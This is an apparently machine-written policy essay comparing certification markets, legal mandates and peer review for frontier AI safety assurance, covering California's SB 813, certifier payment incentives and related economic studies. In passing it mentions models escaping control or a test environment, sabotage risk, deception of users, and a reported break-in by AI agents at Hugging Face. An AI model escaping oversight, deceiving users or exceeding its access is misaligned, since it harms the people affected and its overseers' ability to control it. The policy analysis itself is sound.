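# Certification markets, legal mandates and peer review as ways to assure frontier AI safety

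## Three ways to assure frontier AI safety

Frontier AI safety assurance means giving people outside an AI company good reason to believe that the company manages the dangers of its most capable models. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the best. Laws use cruder criteria. New York's RAISE Act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, covers large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The dangers are large-scale, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or systems that escape their operators' control.

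Private certifiers can sell safety assessments of frontier AI in a market, a legislature can impose duties and punish breaches, or practitioners can inspect one another's work. Many proposals made in 2026 combine these approaches, so much of the dispute is about which one has final authority.

### Why outsiders need someone to check

Developers hold much of the evidence needed to judge whether a frontier model is safe. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts these models with earlier privately built technologies, which outsiders could examine more easily. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, university laboratories can take a medical device apart, and patent holders have to publish how their inventions work. With frontier models, trade secrecy covers the training methods, universities cannot afford to reproduce the largest models, and customers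 see only what comes back through an interface. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can send it test prompts, but Hadfield points out that she cannot learn how often real users send such prompts, what filtering shapes the answers, or whether the company altered the model after she finished.

The developer also gains from a favourable reading of that evidence. It decides whether its own system is too risky to release while pursuing capability, speed and market position, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even if nobody lies, a close-knit team that has worked towards a launch for months may stop raising doubts.

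Frontier AI can also harm people who are not customers and so can't protect themselves by switching to another product. The victim of a cyberattack planned with a model's help, for example, may never have dealt with the model's developer. Lawsuits after the event are a weak corrective. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to worry about the damages it would owe.

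Many industries cope with one of these problems, but the combination causes trouble. If the evidence were public, rivals and academics could correct a self-serving reading of it, and if only customers bore the risk, they could demand proof or refuse to buy.

Developers cannot safely publish all the evidence, because some of it is dangerous. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon, and of the safeguards that prevent this, would help a person trying to make one. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence that the public cannot see, and the public needs good reason to believe what that person reports. Otherwise, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) says in its blueprint for federal legislation, the minimum standard for safety consists of promises that developers made themselves.

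### Assurance, evaluation, audit

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim about safety. A checker gives it to outsiders by examining evidence they cannot see. Most assurance comes from two kinds of checking, which people often confuse.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Can it find and exploit an unknown flaw in a piece of software? Does it deceive its user when deception would help it finish a task? An audit is a check of a company's claims, controls and conduct against a stated standard. It may include evaluations, but the auditor also reads internal records, interviews staff, and asks whether the company ran the tests it says it ran and acted on the results. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it, and reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a figure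 for training compute. The narrower sense keeps evaluation and audit apart.)

The difference matters because a model can do well on every evaluation while the company poorly protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The company may also be running a more dangerous model internally that no outsider has tested. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party work up to December 2025 concentrated on models and seldom looked at how companies govern risk. They also propose four "assurance levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves, since a month on site at the company supports stronger conclusions than a week with a public interface.

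### Four questions that separate the mechanisms

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, writes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes three ingredients. Standards define, in agreed detail, what counts as safe and secure enough. Incentives make developers follow those standards, and range from fines to insurance premiums to the terms of a defence contract. Evidence lets others believe that developers are following them, and can come from disclosure, outside assessment, or whistleblowers with legal protection. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which uses fines as incentives, leaves the standards to a separate Code of Practice, and has prompted argument about how much of the evidence third parties should gather.

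Any workable mechanism needs all of these ingredients, so we distinguish mechanisms by who supplies them: who sets the standard, who checks that it is met, and who can impose a consequence. We also ask who pays, because the incentives Brundage describes act on the developer, and the checker has incentives too.

In a certification market, private bodies compete to assess developers against a standard and issue findings that others rely on. In the most developed version, which Hadfield calls a regulatory market, a government licenses the competing bodies. Under a legal mandate, a statute obliges developers to meet a safety requirement, disclose how they meet it, or submit to a check, with penalties for breach. In professional peer review, practitioners from the same profession or industry inspect one another's safety work against shared standards, as nuclear operators do.

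| | Certification market | Legal mandate | Professional peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Certifiers, sometimes within outcomes that a government fixes | A legislature or agency, which may leave the detail to developers | The profession or an industry body |
| Who checks | Competing private assessors; the developer picks one | Officials, or an auditor whom the statute requires | Practitioners from other companies, or the staff of their joint body |
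| Who pays | The developer, as a customer; sometimes philanthropists | Taxpayers, or the developer under compulsion | Members, in dues or staff time |
| Who can impose a consequence | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing its certificate | A regulator or court, by fines or an order to halt | The body, by censure, suspension or expulsion |

Real arrangements can mix these categories. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, is a legal mandate, but GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as relying on companies to design their own risk management and empowering public bodies to verify their claims. Developers therefore set much of the standard for meeting the duty that the legislature imposed.

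The bottom row matters most. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, wants to know what happens once an evaluator finds a problem. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The RAISE Act's tool is a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A certifier can only withdraw its certificate, which hurts a developer only as much as customers, insurers or the state care about it.

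### What makes a mechanism the main one

The main mechanism is the one whose finding determines what happens when the mechanisms disagree, even if others carry out most of the assessments. For example, a regulator with a small staff may rely on private auditors for nearly everything it knows and still be the main mechanism, provided that its view prevails when they disagree.

Using all three methods would still require a rule for settling disagreements between them. Brundage favours several independent sources of pressure on developers, partly because it is harder to capture all of them than to capture one. This is a reason to have several checks, but it doesn't settle which finding should prevail. Suppose a developer wants to release a model next week. A certifier has passed it, engineers visiting from two other laboratories judge its safeguards too weak, and the regulator has doubts but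 no finding of its own. If one favourable finding is enough, the developer will rely on the certifier's, and so in effect chooses its own checker. If every checker must approve, the strictest one decides, even when it is strict for bad reasons. A third possible rule is that one checker's finding outranks the others.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It found that all three support independent testing before release and bodies that set standards and certify compliance, but disagree over whether government alone should have the final say. The published plans can also lack detail about these institutions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its markup of OpenAI's June proposal, noted that the text describes how state law would be overridden in far more detail than the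 institutions that would carry out the assessments.

Two similar designs show how the test works. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that American securities brokers must join and fund. It writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an equivalent for AI developers, in which a company that contests a finding appeals to the body's own board, then to a supervising agency, and then to a federal court. The industry would have considerable influence over the rules and the body's staff would examine developers, but the legal mandate is the main mechanism because the agency could overturn the result. Hadfield's regulatory market also places a government above a private checker, but a developer in good standing with its licensed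 certifier is automatically in good standing with the government. Officials can suspend the certifier's licence if its methods fall short, but its findings hold as long as it is licensed, so the market is the main mechanism.

The test for the main mechanism concerns findings about safety. A court that enforces a certifier's contract does not reassess the certifier's judgement of the model, so courts' authority over every private arrangement does not make the law the main mechanism everywhere.

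### Three hard cases

According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028. This is a legal mandate, although the auditor may be a private firm that charges a fee and has competitors, as in a certification market. The statute creates both the duty to be audited and the obligations the auditor checks, and the auditor gathers evidence for the state to use in enforcement. The classification would change if the statute made the auditor's report conclusive, so that a clean audit barred the state from acting, because the auditor would then be the main mechanism. The requirement to hire an auditor does little by itself to show which category the scheme belongs in, since Hadfield's regulatory market also includes such a requirement.

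California's two auditing laws of September 2026, by contrast, create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that no developer has to obtain an audit to do business in the state. An audit can, however, reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits. The result is a state-regulated certification market in which the legal duties fall on those who sell audits. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is even further from a mandate, because it creates demand for auditors but no statutory duty. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House statement, the signatories promised to hire an external auditor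 by the end of December.

One way is for a laboratory to invite in a non-profit research group. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field, at the lowest of their four levels. METR later investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of that investigation at $400,000 in tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of a model, and OpenAI paid for them.

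Judged by the four questions, the arrangement between METR and Anthropic is an early, incomplete certification market. It has a private assessor and a willing client, but no settled standard and no certificate to withdraw. The people on both sides are researchers who read the same papers, but the arrangement is not peer review, because METR is not a frontier developer and does not open its own models to Anthropic in return. The developer also decides whom to invite and how much to show them. Non-profit status does not change the classification, and Hadfield expressly allows for non-profit certifiers, but it may affect how far the assessor accommodates the client.

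OpenAI and Anthropic have run safety assessments of each other's systems. This is a minimal form of peer review. Practitioners in the same industry examined one another's work, and each side accepted the same exposure, but the exchange did not create a common standard or a body that could suspend either company for a bad result. Testing without this reciprocity is different. A laboratory that buys access to a competitor's product, tests it uninvited and publishes the failures may perform a public service, but it has taken on no professional obligation, and it profits from bad results about as directly as the developer profits from good ones.

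### Who argues for which

Hadfield, who supports certification markets, developed the regulatory market proposal with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Brundage founded a non-profit institute, AVERI, to press for independent audits of the leading laboratories (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). In a paper with Dreksler and others, he proposes that private organisations carry out most audits under public oversight. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, that already do such assessments.

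Three proposals rely on legal mandates. Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that from its first day could block a model's release. Under ARI's proposal, the government could use outside help but would remain the central regulatory authority. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, would bar the public release of any model that fails a mandatory review.

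*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues for professional self-government, drawing on industry safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power. Thomas also supports an industry body, but would put a federal agency over it. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), testing would at first be voluntary and take place up to 30 days before release. It could later become a condition of entering the American market, which would turn his proposal from peer review into a legal mandate. Altman prefers a U.S.-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

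## Certification markets: the design and the argument for it

Hadfield and Clark first proposed their market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), starts from two problems with existing rules. Legislatures cannot turn a goal, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make toxins, into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with the models. When legislatures leave the detail to companies and industry standards bodies, private actors end up choosing how much risk the public bears. Hadfield and Clark propose that government choose the goal and licensed private firms compete to find ways of meeting it.

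### How the market would work

The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Hadfield suggests, for example, that an AI model should not raise the risk of a non-state actor developing a bioweapon beyond what other tools already create.

Officials then announce when they expect to license certifiers and the date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. Hadfield and Clark call the certifiers "private regulators", and each later design has its own name for them. An expert panel examines the applicants. In the bioweapons example, a certifier must persuade the panel that its tests justify high confidence that a model can resist the best available attacks. The panel decides what "high confidence" means, and it re-examines the certifiers often in the early years, when nobody knows much about how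 to test for this danger.

Each developer chooses a licensed certifier and pays it. The certifier turns the public goal into detailed rules for its clients. It might write a testing protocol and run the tests, or build software that samples a client's systems continuously. The government can also authorise it to collect fines. A developer that finds its certifier slow or expensive can switch to another. Hadfield and Clark want certifiers to compete on the cost and efficiency of their service, but not on how well they protect the public, which the licence is supposed to guarantee.

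Officials mostly supervise the certifiers, who in turn oversee the developers. They audit the certifiers' results, for instance by running their own attacks on certified systems. Because several certifiers hold licences, the government can close one that fails and developers can switch to another.

The same firms could work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven certifiers of facial recognition software, of which three audit training data, three run statistical tests on the results and one convenes juries. Each country licenses the certifiers whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one whose licences cover the markets it wants to enter. The countries don't have to agree on a technical standard. Hadfield and Clark count this as an advantage because they think the United States and China are unlikely to agree on one.

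### Joining by law or by choice

Hadfield and Clark would penalise any developer that fails to engage a licensed certifier or falls out of good standing with one.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball draws much of his inspiration from Hadfield and Clark, but he would reward developers for taking part rather than require them to. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. A developer that passed would receive a liability shield, meaning protection from damages claims for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could not sue the developer for their losses unless it had been reckless, deceitful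 or grossly negligent. The shield would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an internal system that escapes its test environment and defrauds people.

Ball also gives the government a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark do. His commission would judge whether applicants are technically capable and independent of the industry, but would have no broad power to make rules. Hadfield and Clark rely on publicly chosen outcomes to keep the market answerable to voters. Ball would let certifiers set nearly all of the standard, though legislators could set numerical targets once there is enough data on real harms. He would also regulate whole companies rather than single models, because developers change their models almost weekly.

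Fathom, where Ball held a fellowship when he wrote the paper, sponsored SB 813, a bill with a similar design by California State Senator Jerry McNerney. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, records that Fathom hoped to become a certifier under the bill and believed only a handful of organisations could qualify. The bill's original shield was much wider than Ball's. It covered personal injury and property damage whether or not a customer had misused the model, protected businesses that deployed a certified product as well as its developer, and excluded only intentional misconduct.

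### The premises and the objections to them

The argument for any of these designs needs five things to be true:

1. Government lacks the expertise to write and update technical rules for frontier AI.
2. Private certifiers can acquire that expertise.
3. Competition keeps their methods current.
4. The threat of losing a licence keeps them honest.
5. Developers will take part.

Ball worries more about government's equipment and funding than about its people. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he expects that governing frontier AI will require using it. Congress can also underfund an agency that both parties support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but has outdated computer systems and too little funding. Because of trade secrecy, even a government that hired excellent engineers might not know what it needs to.

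Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited capable experts despite government pay scales and slow procedures. The larger difficulty is that officials who know too little to regulate developers may also know too little to tell a good certifier from a bad one. Hadfield replies that judging results takes a different kind of expertise from writing technical rules, and perhaps less of it. This is convincing for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes. It is much less convincing for bioweapons, because the aim is to prevent even one attack, so officials can't compare certifiers by how many attacks their clients' models have assisted. The expert panel in Hadfield and Clark's example would have to judge the certifiers' methods directly, which would take much the same knowledge as the certifiers have. Hadfield and Clark accept that government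 would still have to recruit more technical staff. Government's lack of expertise is a good reason to buy outside help, but a weak reason to expect the state to manage with little expertise of its own.

Private firms might do better, and some already do this work. Hadfield and Clark mention METR, whose founder came from OpenAI, and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its systems could help people make biological weapons faster. Ball is confident that philanthropists would pay for more, but there are few such firms now. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill on AI auditors and had an interest in saying so,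 but Fathom's estimate of a handful of qualified organisations also suggests a shortage.

Hadfield and Clark expect that once developers must buy the service by a known date, donors will expand the existing non-profits and investors will back new companies. That is plausible where the law compels the purchase, but much less so where developers can opt out. The new companies would also recruit from the laboratories, and some recruits would own shares in their former employers. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent laboratory employees off the certifiers' boards, or capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

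This proposal differs from ordinary contracting out in that it relies on competition. Hadfield and Clark argue that government engineers lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of testing AI, while a market would attract investors willing to risk money on several methods at once. Ball thinks certifiers would also specialise. One might write standards for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers usually cannot monitor how people use them.

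There may be too few frontier developers to support competing certifiers. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market, since each certifier needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. If the six companies that signed the White House accord were the whole market, three certifiers would have two clients each on average. A global market would help, and governments could limit any one certifier's share, but Hadfield's own paper includes a discouraging precedent. The 1938 law behind FINRA, the securities brokers' body, allowed for more than one such organisation, yet FINRA now has a monopoly.

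The Senate committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for business have a reason to lower their standards, so a great deal depends on the licence. Hadfield answers that a certifier may want to please its clients, but it loses its entire market share if the government finds that it has failed. She does not claim that this rules out capture, in which the checker comes to serve those it checks, but she thinks capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, and possibly less.

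Ball adds a collective penalty. When the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their liability shield. Suppose two developers sign up with the most lenient certifier, and one of them releases a model that causes a disaster. If the certifier loses its licence, the other developer is open to lawsuits too, so it had a reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it to be one, so that officials will reserve it for serious misconduct. But they may be reluctant to use it at all, because punishing one careless certifier would expose companies that had done nothing wrong.

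Governments have neglected this kind of supervision before. Hadfield and Clark point out that the credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. They admit that their design cannot create political will, but they expect it to make oversight cheaper, since officials would watch perhaps five or ten certifiers instead of a thousand companies. That saving mostly disappears for frontier AI, because there might be about as many certifiers as developers.

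Whether developers will take part depends on the design. Hadfield and Clark would require them to, if a legislature is willing to pass the law. Ball would attract them with a liability shield, which he also thinks is justified on its merits. He argues that American law already protects the providers of technologies that much else depends on. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the telephone company. Because a developer of general intelligence could in some sense foresee almost any misuse, ordinary liability might have no natural limit. It would also leave judges and juries with no knowledge of AI to write the first safety standards. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury compensation programme.

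The Senate committee's staff objected that a liability shield removes the reason to be careful. A certified developer would gain little by looking for new dangers, and a business using its product would have a reason not to look, since its findings might later help prove intent. In the staff's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Ball's narrower shield would probably not protect such a company, because it excludes recklessness. But his comparison with vaccines weakens his argument, because the vaccine programme pays injured people through an administrative scheme in place of a lawsuit, and his outline includes nothing equivalent. Someone hurt through the misuse of a certified model would recover nothing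 from the developer unless they could prove at least gross negligence.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the 2025 bill, even though its legal shield offered their members something close to immunity. The Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms, such as "heightened care", and of the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. These associations represent a much wider group than the few frontier developers, some of which might have taken a different view. Still, their opposition suggests that legal protection may not be enough to make companies join.

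### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began as a full certification market. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. Applicants would submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing specific dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The attorney general could approve or reject the plan but not change it. Certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry.

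At the committee hearing on 29 April 2025, Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. Business groups, trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed it. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had taken reasonable care by meeting a sound industry standard. They said the shield would make a difference only if the certifier's standards were poor.

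McNerney agreed to weaken it. Originally, a certificate would have defeated a claim even if the injured person proved negligence. After the amendments, a certificate created a rebuttable presumption of due care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person overturned that assumption with evidence. Businesses that merely deployed a certified product lost their protection. The amendments also required certifiers to assess particular models and applications rather than whole companies, the reverse of what Ball recommends.

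By June 2026 the bill had dropped the shield and proposed a state commission. Its seven members would include two people from AI companies, an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general. The commission would write a minimum standard, for checking whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced standard, for systems that went substantially further. Specially qualified auditors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would apply the advanced standard. In this respect the bill had moved closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, since a public body would define good performance and private experts would check for it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. An Assembly committee suggested adding staff or setting up working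 groups.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consider their expertise and independence. The law creates no commission, but the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result.

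| | Bill of March 2025 | Bill of June 2026 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the certifiers | The attorney general | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the safety standard | Each certifier, in a plan the state approves | The commission, at two levels | Nobody in particular; the agency considers existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs |
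| What an audit does in a damages case | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct | Gives no special protection | Counts as evidence |

The law keeps little of Hadfield and Clark's design beyond the licensing of certifiers. It sets no outcome that a frontier model must achieve, does not mention certificates, and expressly allows any developer to operate in California without an audit.

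### What a developer gains without the shield

Only one sentence of the law affects lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about existing law, this adds little, because courts would have heard such evidence anyway. A developer may find it useful to have the point in writing, but may also worry that an audit would create a detailed record of its weaknesses, which an injured person's lawyers could try to obtain.

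Dropping the shield therefore removes most of the financial reason to join, and probably changes which developers do. Ball's version appeals most to developers that fear being sued, which may well be the ones that most need checking. A voluntary audit with only a modest legal benefit appeals instead to developers that expect a good result and want to show it to customers. A good result can be worth real money. Ball expects companies in regulated industries to care about a supplier's reputation, and the Senate committee's staff thought the trust of consumers and government purchasers might be incentive enough. But a developer that expects a bad report can stay out and lose little.

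The change also weakens the discipline on certifiers. Ball wanted a lax certifier's clients to lose something valuable when the state revoked that certifier's licence. But if California suspends an IVO, its clients lose the use of a credential, and their old audits may carry less weight with a jury. The IVO's finding also doesn't bind a court, which can find a developer negligent even after hearing that its model passed the audit.

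A shield carried the dangers that the committee's staff described, and California avoided them. The state still has a way of identifying competent auditors, which other laws could use. The auditor register in AB 1405, the companion measure by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, fits this reading. According to the Senate committee's 2025 summary, auditors would enrol before performing audits that California law required. As of July 2026, however, California had not enacted a requirement for independent audits of AI. Earlier versions of several bills, including SB 53, the state's frontier AI statute, had contained one, but it was removed each time. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. If they were right, the new laws make a later mandate easier to pass.

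Demand may also come from outside California. Annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028, the year by which California must have its criteria ready, and a firm with California's designation would be an obvious candidate to carry them out. A discussion draft that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed IVO and would send suspected violations to the Attorney General. That would restore the compulsion in Hadfield and Clark's design, though the government would decide what to do about the findings.

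California's scheme will take time to show results. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from McNerney's office, the law takes effect on 1 January. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, starting no earlier than twelve months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time allowed for writing the criteria, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

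## Who pays the certifier, and what that does to its findings

California bans audit fees that depend on the result, so a developer can't openly buy a pass, but it can still hire a different certifier next year. A certifier that the developer chooses and pays can therefore lose business if it fails the developer, and may win business if it becomes known as lenient. It can help a client pass without lying, by running fewer tests, accepting a promise to fix a problem instead of the fix itself, or settling every doubtful case in the client's favour.

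A lenient certifier also risks losing its licence, and with it all of its clients. Whether that risk outweighs the risk of losing one client by being strict depends mainly on how likely officials are to catch a false pass and how many clients the certifier has.

### When a false pass pays

Here is an illustration with invented figures. A certifier has n clients, each worth $50 million to it, and one of them deserves to fail. If the certifier fails that client, there is a one-in-two chance that it leaves, so honesty costs the certifier an expected $25 million. If the certifier passes it and officials find out, the certifier loses its licence and all n clients, worth $50 million × n. Writing p for the chance of detection, a false pass pays when

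p × 50n < 25, or p < 1/(2n).

| Clients | Loss if officials detect a false pass | A false pass pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 50% |
| 2 | $100 million | 25% |
| 4 | $200 million | 12.5% |
| 6 | $300 million | 8.3% |

A certifier with many clients has more reason to be honest, because it could lose all of them if it is caught giving one a false pass. Frontier AI has so few developers that a certifier might have only two clients. False passes would then be profitable unless officials caught at least a quarter of them. A single certifier for all six signatories of the White House accord would lower that threshold to about 8%, but it would have no competitors. Officials could also hardly close it, since that would leave the whole industry uncertified.

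Their reluctance matters because p is the chance that officials both detect a false pass and revoke the licence. If they detect half of all false passes but revoke the licence in only one in five of those cases, p is 10%, and a certifier with four clients still gains by cheating. The problem is worse when one client is much larger than the others. If one developer supplies 60% of a certifier's income, the certifier gains by giving that developer a false pass whenever the chance of punishment is below 30%, however many small clients it also has.

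Now suppose a public body assigns the certifier and pays it a fixed fee. The developer can no longer dismiss a certifier for failing it, so the expected loss of $25 million disappears, and even a small chance of detection makes a deliberate false pass unprofitable. But the certifier can still save money by doing less work. If a thorough audit costs $10 million more than a superficial one, a certifier with four clients gains by doing superficial audits when the chance of losing its licence is below 5%. Certifiers therefore still need supervision, but less of it than when developers pay them.

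Real certifiers also care about their professional reputations, and their staff may refuse to sign a false report. But p could be very small for the dangers that matter most. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might hold an undeserved certificate for years because nobody tried to use it that way.

### What economic theory says about certifiers

Even an honest certifier may choose to tell the public very little. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in 1999 with a model of a monopoly certifier that sets a fee and decides in advance how much of what it learns it will disclose. Suppose product values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier gives its stamp to every seller that pays. Buyers value a stamped product at the average, $50, and assume that an unstamped one is worthless. Every seller, including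 the seller of the worst product, will therefore pay up to $50 for the stamp, so the certifier earns the most it can while telling buyers nothing. If some products are harmful, the certifier discloses just enough to exclude them, and the stamp shows only that a product met a minimum standard.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The seller of an excellent product prefers a certifier that will show how good it is, and certifiers compete for such clients.

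In Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro's 2012 model of credit ratings, two competing agencies can leave investors worse informed than a monopoly would. An agency may exaggerate a bond's quality to win business, the company issuing the bond can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. A second agency gives the company another chance of a flattering rating. Concern for reputation restrains the agencies, but this restraint is weakest in a boom, when many investors are trusting and few bonds fail.

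The two models give different results for competition largely because they are based on different assumptions about the audience. In Lizzeri's model, buyers think the worst of any seller without a certificate. A bank choosing an AI supplier might behave like that, and might ask to see the full report. But the people whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease would harm are not choosing a supplier, so their suspicion puts no pressure on anyone. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model also suggests requiring developers, as a simple precaution, to disclose every assessment they commission, including those they would prefer to discard.

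*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. Each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see that decision, then choose whether to take safety precautions, which would slow them in the race to market. In the main example, good testing costs the regulator 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor testing costs nothing and catches none. The government has 1.2 units to spend on the regulator for each company the regulator oversees.

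Spending the money on a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches doesn't work. Companies that face a good regulator behave well, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent. It does better by giving up on testing, and then the companies go back to cutting corners.

The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, is to pay every regulator and take the money back if the government discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. A good regulator's clients behave, so it keeps the 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2. A lax regulator's clients misbehave, so it loses the payment and ends up with nothing. This makes good testing more profitable, although some regulators in the simulations still lapse. Good testing becomes unprofitable, however, if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. A good regulator then catches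 both of two unsafe companies only 36% of the time, and its expected payment of about 0.43 does not cover its costs.

The model gives good reason to pay certifiers for looking, even in years when they find nothing. It is weaker evidence about the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own certifiers, because its companies decide how safely to behave but cannot choose a lenient regulator. The vigilant incentive also works only if the government can discover what the regulators missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that this requires a separate public institution to monitor AI companies. They simulate 50 companies that learn by imitating successful rivals, and concede that the large companies at the frontier may plan further ahead.

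### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

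The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, which the researchers picked at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
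- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with what the plants actually emitted into the air and water. Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges' readings showed 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract scrutiny.

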